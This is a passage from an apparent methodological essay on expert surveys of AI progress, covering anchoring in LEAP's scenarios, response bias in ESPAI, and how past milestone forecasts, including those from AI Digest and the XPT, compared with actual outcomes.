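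### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The options offered to respondents are part of the wording. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030, and its slow scenario includes quite a lot:

- AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours.
- It can make a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as one from a major record label.
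- Robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard argued that the "slow" scenario was AGI or close to it, and wanted the lowest option to describe little or no progress. The concern was *anchoring*, the tendency of answers to drift towards the numbers or options in a question. A respondent who sees such a scenario labelled "slow" may conclude that sensible people expect at least that much progress.

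The programming item looks less demanding now than it did in November 2025, when Bouchard wrote. But a survey can anchor its respondents even if its lowest option turns out to be right.

Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP report, replied in a personal capacity. He said that panelists were choosing the scenario that would match best, so anything slower than the "slow" scenario would still count as slow, and he trusted them to understand that. Adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long question, and other LEAP questions allowed for very little progress. Murphy also said that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which suggests that no description would have seemed slow to everybody.

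The "best match" rule makes clear which box a pessimist should tick, but it doesn't prevent anchoring. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that the results showed no sign of strong anchoring, since the slow scenario got only 28%. Bouchard answered that nobody can tell from one version of a question what another version would have produced. Bouchard is right, because anchoring would also cause a low figure for "slow".

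A split test would be fairly cheap. Half of the panel would get a fourth option, "little progress beyond 2025". Because people may simply avoid the ends of a list, a third group should get an extra option at the top instead. Murphy said LEAP was running tests of wording effects, though he didn't say that this question was among them.

Murphy agreed that the report should add the words "best matching" to its results. He didn't agree to change the scenarios, although Tereick accepted that an option below all three might have been better.

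The same question had a second problem. It asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal explains the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The expert thinks 90% of the panel will say it happened if it does, and 10% will say so if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. LEAP scores answers by their squared error, so the expert's best answer is 26% rather than the 20% chance they give rapid progress. If LEAP used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 10%, because that is the more likely outcome.

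Few respondents would work this out in the middle of a survey, and at least one forecaster on the panel later said that he had misread the question. The institute has since corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defends asking about the panel on the grounds that a vote in 2030 can be scored, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. titotal suggests asking experts first for their own probability and then for a forecast of the panel's vote. That seems the best solution for any milestone that a panel will judge.

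### Who replied to ESPAI

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) replied. AI Impacts had first tried the survey with and without a $50 reward on small random groups. The reward clearly raised the response rate, so AI Impacts offered it to everyone.

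A low response rate does harm only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To check, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents:

| Group | How common among respondents |
|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common as among non-respondents |
| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited |
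| People in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited |

Most of these characteristics had no clear connection with the forecasts, but region did. People who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than others did. They made up about 39% of those who answered the question. If they were 84% as likely to reply as average, their true share would be about 46%. Correcting for this would move the forecast earlier by less than a year, which is much smaller than the effects of wording.

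Public records don't show what non-respondents think about AI, so the team can only work out how large a bias would have to be to matter. If people who expect machines to do every task within 20 years were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, and the answers follow the bell curve used above, the true median wait would be about 27 years instead of 20. Even this bias would matter less than whether the survey asks for years or probabilities.

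Grace argues in the *FAQ* that the real bias is small. Her argument is mainly about the survey's best-known result, a median chance of at least 5% that AI causes human extinction or something similar:

- The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have decided whether to reply because of the questions about risk.
- About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end.
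- Only 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers can't have been a large share.
- People who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%.

The last point is the most persuasive, because people with little interest in AI risk are unlikely to have joined in order to promote it. Some bias may remain, since Grace accepts that some people recognise her name or the survey, and that safety researchers are probably keener to take part. She suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents answer differently. A milestone survey would also need a similar check for the dates, which she doesn't make.

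### What the critics object to

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In their University College London survey, mentioned earlier, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation.

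The two surveys are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which they can see already. But comparing them shows how much the choice of question affects readers' impressions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* begins with the headlines that followed the 2023 ESPAI, all of them about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines left out the other half of the survey's question, about permanent and severe disempowerment.

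The critics' survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a lower response rate than ESPAI, though the published figures are hard to compare. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, the share of the 99,516 people invited who started the survey. Grace gives 4% for the same survey, which matches the 4,260 responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. Counted by starts, ESPAI's rate would be about 18%. A team should publish the number of people at every stage so that readers can calculate the rate they want.

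The main results of the 2024 ESPAI don't appear to be out yet. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that they should be out soon. The *FAQ* gives only a few details. The 2024 survey asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Twelve out of tens of thousands gave one, and two of those twelve wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

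### Testing the scale on more people

The interviews might produce a list of milestones that 24 people put in the same order with similar spacing. But those people all agreed to talk for an hour about the future of AI, and many will know each other's work, so they may have more in common than the people who answer the survey. The team should therefore test the order and spacing again on the survey's answers, as it did with the small group of newcomers, but separately for industry and academia, for each region and for each wording.

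This affects how the team assigns questions to respondents. ESPAI asked each respondent about four of its 39 tasks, which gave about 250 forecasts for each task. If it chose the tasks at random, only about 20 people dated both tasks in any given pair, which is too few to say much about order, and comparing medians from different groups of people can mislead. With ten milestones and 300 respondents, each pair would get about 40 answers if each person dated four milestones, and 300 if everyone dated all ten.

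A team with a long invitation list can test its questions on part of the list first. ESPAI sent its pilot to about 2,000 addresses. A 15% response rate would bring in 300 replies, or 150 for each of two versions of a question. The team would then have a good chance of noticing a wording that makes predicted waits 40% longer, and could fix it before inviting the other 18,000 people.

In a field of a few hundred people, a pilot that size would leave no one to survey, so the team will have to test its scale in the survey itself. The team should state in its preregistered plan what it will do if the scale fails. For instance, if academics and people in industry order two milestones differently, the team could report the two groups separately and leave that pair out of the common scale.

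## Comparing the forecasts with what happened

Once AI systems start to reach the milestones, the team can check whether the forecasts were right about the dates, the order of the milestones, and the gaps between them. Forecasts are often right about one of these and wrong about another.

Suppose a group of experts agrees on waits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 years for milestones A to D. Here are three ways things could turn out:

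| | A | B | C | D | Dates | Order | Ratios between waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | | | |
| Everything is twice as fast | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Progress speeds up | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Right for A only | Right | Wrong |
| The errors cancel out | 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 | Right on average | Wrong for two pairs | Wrong |

In the first outcome, the forecast for D is off by eight years, but the common scale has worked because halving every forecast wait gives the right dates. In the last outcome, two forecasts are too early and two are too late. Someone who checked only for bias would find none, even though every forecast wait is wrong by a factor of two.

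Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, scored their scenario by its pace instead of its dates. In February 2026 they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and in July they raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff to superintelligence that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, if nothing else changed. For the February estimate, grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, but treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Because the result depends on how the predictions are averaged, a survey team should choose its averaging method before it sees the results.

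### Milestones that haven't arrived

Suppose experts predict that ten milestones will be reached in 2035, and the team checks them in 2030. Any milestone reached by then came earlier than predicted, and none can be late yet. If the team scores only the milestones that have been reached, the experts will look too cautious however good their forecasts are.

The simplest correction is to count a milestone as late if it has not been reached by its forecast date. A better one is to compare the number of milestones reached by a given date with the number expected from the experts' probabilities. If the experts gave each of 20 milestones a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, about six should have arrived by then. This test uses every milestone, including those that experts expect much later. The order test can also use unreached milestones, because the team knows which of two milestones came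 first as soon as one arrives.

### ESPAI's first two surveys

The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median forecasts from the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI with what AI could do in 2023. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks. Among the 2016 forecasts, he counts six that were too early and six too late, and concludes that the experts had no consistent bias. His table seems to contain seven or eight that were too early, depending on whether a miss of half a year counts, but that hardly changes the conclusion.

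Leaving the unreached milestones out of the 2016 results would make the experts look too cautious. Of the 11 tasks that AI had achieved, six came earlier than forecast, two in the forecast year and three later. Another five tasks were overdue, including folding laundry and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

The experts had dated nine tasks to 2022 or earlier, and AI had achieved ten by the end of that year. Only four tasks were on both lists, but the errors cancelled out, so the totals nearly matched.

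The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine tasks had arrived by 2023, three of them before the survey began, and the respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. All nine also arrived before their median forecast dates, but that alone is weak evidence, because the earliest median date was 2024 and so no forecast could yet have turned out too early.

Here are the nine tasks that Alexander counts as achieved in both of his tables:

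| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2020.5 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort lists longer than any in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer factual questions that are easy to look up | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 |
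| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

Excluding ties, the 2016 forecasts had 16 of 22 pairs in the right order. The 2022 forecasts had 12 of 21, which is close to what guessing would give. Alexander likewise finds a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order the 2022 experts expected and the actual order.

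Adding the tasks that AI hadn't achieved makes the 2022 order look better. This comparison excludes two tasks that Alexander marks as achieved in one table but not in the other. Among pairs in which AI had achieved only one task, each survey got the order right about 70% of the time. But more than half of the correct pairs in 2022 involve three tasks that respondents expected in 2025. AI had already achieved two of these, grouping images and writing Python code, the year before the survey, so respondents deserve little credit for expecting them soon.

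The 2016 forecasts were fairly accurate for tasks that experts thought were near. For each of the five tasks in the table with forecast waits of three to seven years, the actual wait was within 20% of the forecast. The four tasks with forecast waits of ten years took only five or six. However, those four are early arrivals from a group of 15 tasks that experts expected in 2026, and nine of the 15 hadn't arrived when Alexander checked. The whole group can't be scored until the end of 2026.

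Many tasks have the same median forecast. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and six were exactly ten. Even if each date is reasonable, these answers give little information about the order of the tasks or the time between them.

Alexander suggests that experts choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever year it is. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical forecast date moved three years later. If experts always say "about six years" for a medium problem, they will eventually be right, and a survey taken six years before the problem is solved will look accurate. This may also explain why the 2016 survey did so well. A team should therefore wait for more than one wave before concluding that its respondents are accurate.

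The 2016 forecast for the Python task was five years too late. In 2022, the experts predicted that AI would be able to do the task in three years, although it had been able to since 2021. In the 2023 survey that Grace and colleagues describe, respondents expected it to come first among 39 tasks, so they at least ranked it correctly.

### Verdicts that depend on the wording

Some of Alexander's verdicts would change if a judge applied the survey's full wording:

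- **Folding laundry.** Alexander's table says "as well as the best humans". The survey asked about matching the quality and speed of the median clothing-store employee, which is much easier.
- **Explaining moves.** The explanation has to *feel* concise and complete to a layperson. A convincing but false explanation would pass.
- **Looking up facts.** AI must answer "any" such question better than an expert with internet access. On a strict reading, one bad answer is enough to fail.
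- **Poker.** In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series champion. All three judges accepted this, but playing "well enough to win" a tournament is not the same as winning one.

The two tasks with inconsistent verdicts are transcribing accented speech and making a video of a scene from a new angle. The survey requires transcription as good as a typical human's and a "realistic" video, but neither requirement specifies a test.

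More generally, ESPAI's forecasts are hard to check because they are about when a task will be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe that directly. No AI had beaten the best Angry Birds players by 2023, but perhaps no leading lab had tried. A team that wants to score its forecasts should ask when somebody will demonstrate the ability, and ask separately about feasibility if it cares about the difference.

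The verdicts on mathematics have changed since 2023. Experts in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, and experts in 2022 expected it in 2037. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The 2066 forecast now looks about 40 years too late, although a strict judge could still say the full milestone hasn't been met, because it requires AI to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to think of the theorems itself.

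### A mistake that many groups shared

Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI also forecast when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their combined forecast was 2050, 27 years after the survey. That was later than the forecast for any of the other 38 tasks, and three years later than the forecast for machines doing every task better than people.

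According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the forecast was 24 years too late, and the predicted order was also wrong, because machines still couldn't do every task. Even if it doesn't hold up, the hundreds of other open problems AI had solved by October suggest the forecast was much too late.

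Other groups made a similar mistake. In the 2024 ESPAI results that Todd links to, the median answer from over 1,000 researchers was about 2054. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, even though LEAP also counts substantial help from AI. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, with about a one in four chance before 2030. That question also requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could resolve years after AI solves the problem. A team that compares the order of milestones across surveys needs to check that the surveys use the same criteria for when a milestone is met.

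If a team had interviewed researchers in 2023, it would probably have found wide agreement that solving open mathematics problems would be one of the later milestones for AI. The team might therefore have kept this milestone to mark the far end of its scale. But the researchers could all have understood the question in the same way and still have been wrong about which abilities would be hard to develop in AI.

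### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Surveys about a single year get their results sooner. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people at around the start of 2025 to forecast several numbers for the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the results:

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
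| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

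The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, although respondents clearly underestimated progress on Cybench. Some had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these might attract scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would report as well as what AI could do.

The FrontierMath result makes the respondents look slightly better at forecasting than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts, which were more accurate partly because these respondents had seen most of a year's expected progress happen at once.

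Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many people expected it to double or triple. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting far more people to name technology as the country's main problem than actually did.

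The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that rating as well. OpenAI removed the persuasion category, so that question had no answer. A milestone that relies on a company's own scale needs a rule for how to judge it if the company changes the scale.

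These respondents were unusually likely to expect fast progress. Half thought machines would be able to do every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of results wasn't enough to tell whose longer-term view was better.

### Which groups forecast best

In October 2026, Todd scored about 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. He suggests that events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

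Some forecasts were far too low. As a LEAP panelist, Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. He also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the same date, and AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July.

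Todd checked the forecasts in October, which makes underestimates easier to find. A forecast for December is already wrong if the result has passed it, but one that looks too high still has two months to come true. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. The timing can't explain a gap as large as 32% against 94%, but it's a reason to repeat the count after the deadline. Todd also says that he and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by now, so people didn't underestimate everything about AI.

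The XPT provides a more systematic comparison. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that have resolved. On four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, these were the average and lowest probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four questions | 24.6% | 9.7% |
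| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where this made them less accurate. Their median forecast was for machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters said 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. People who expect fast progress everywhere will look skilled in whichever field speeds up, and a survey that covers only AI can't distinguish them from people who understand AI better.

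Superforecasters sometimes expect AI milestones sooner than experts do. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

In the tournament, individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was much better than a typical individual's but still didn't beat extending the trend. If a milestone has a measurable trend, the survey team should therefore publish the date obtained by extending it beside the experts' date, so that readers can later see whether the experts were more accurate.

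Accuracy on the short-term questions also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so a team can't assume that the experts who were right about its first three milestones are right about the last one.

### What the record can say about interviews

None of these reviews compares milestones drawn from interviews with milestones written without them, so their results can't show whether interviews make forecasts more accurate. Most of ESPAI's tasks date from 2016, and AI Digest mainly used existing benchmarks.

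One result suggests a limit to how much interviews can improve forecasts. The question about unsolved mathematics was new in 2023, and Grace and colleagues say they tested the new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. The question is fairly clear, and the milestone is easier to date than most ESPAI tasks. If the September 2026 solution is correct, the forecast was still about nine times too long, at 27 years instead of three. Even if the wording had doubled the forecast, as asking for probabilities instead of years did for machines doing every task, correcting it would have left the forecast more than four times too long.

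Better wording removes the error that comes from people picturing different events, but it can't remove a mistake they all make about AI. It does make that mistake visible, because a team with a vague milestone could have argued in 2026 about whether it had been reached.

To find out whether interviews also improve accuracy, a team would need to run an experiment:

1. Choose about 20 topics, such as AI in mathematics or in software.
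2. For each topic, write one milestone using interviews. Have an experienced question writer, who hasn't seen the interviews, write another for roughly the same number of years ahead.
3. Randomly give each respondent one version for each topic.
4. Have judges decide when each milestone arrived, without telling them who wrote it or what the forecasts were.
5. Compare how often the judges agree, how far out the dates are as ratios of waiting time, and how many pairs came in the expected order.

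The team should compare the two versions within each topic. If AI suddenly speeds up, the forecasts for both versions will be too late, so 20 topics will be much weaker evidence than 20 independent trials. The team should also publish both lists in advance, because a milestone that never arrives would otherwise be easy to forget. Most milestones should be due within about five years, so that someone is still around to score them.

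A team can make a similar comparison with less work if it has already tested its first and final drafts on separate groups of newcomers. It can keep both sets of forecasts and score them as the milestones are reached. One test this small would show little about accuracy, but several teams could combine their results. Even a single team would learn whether judges find the final draft easier to score.
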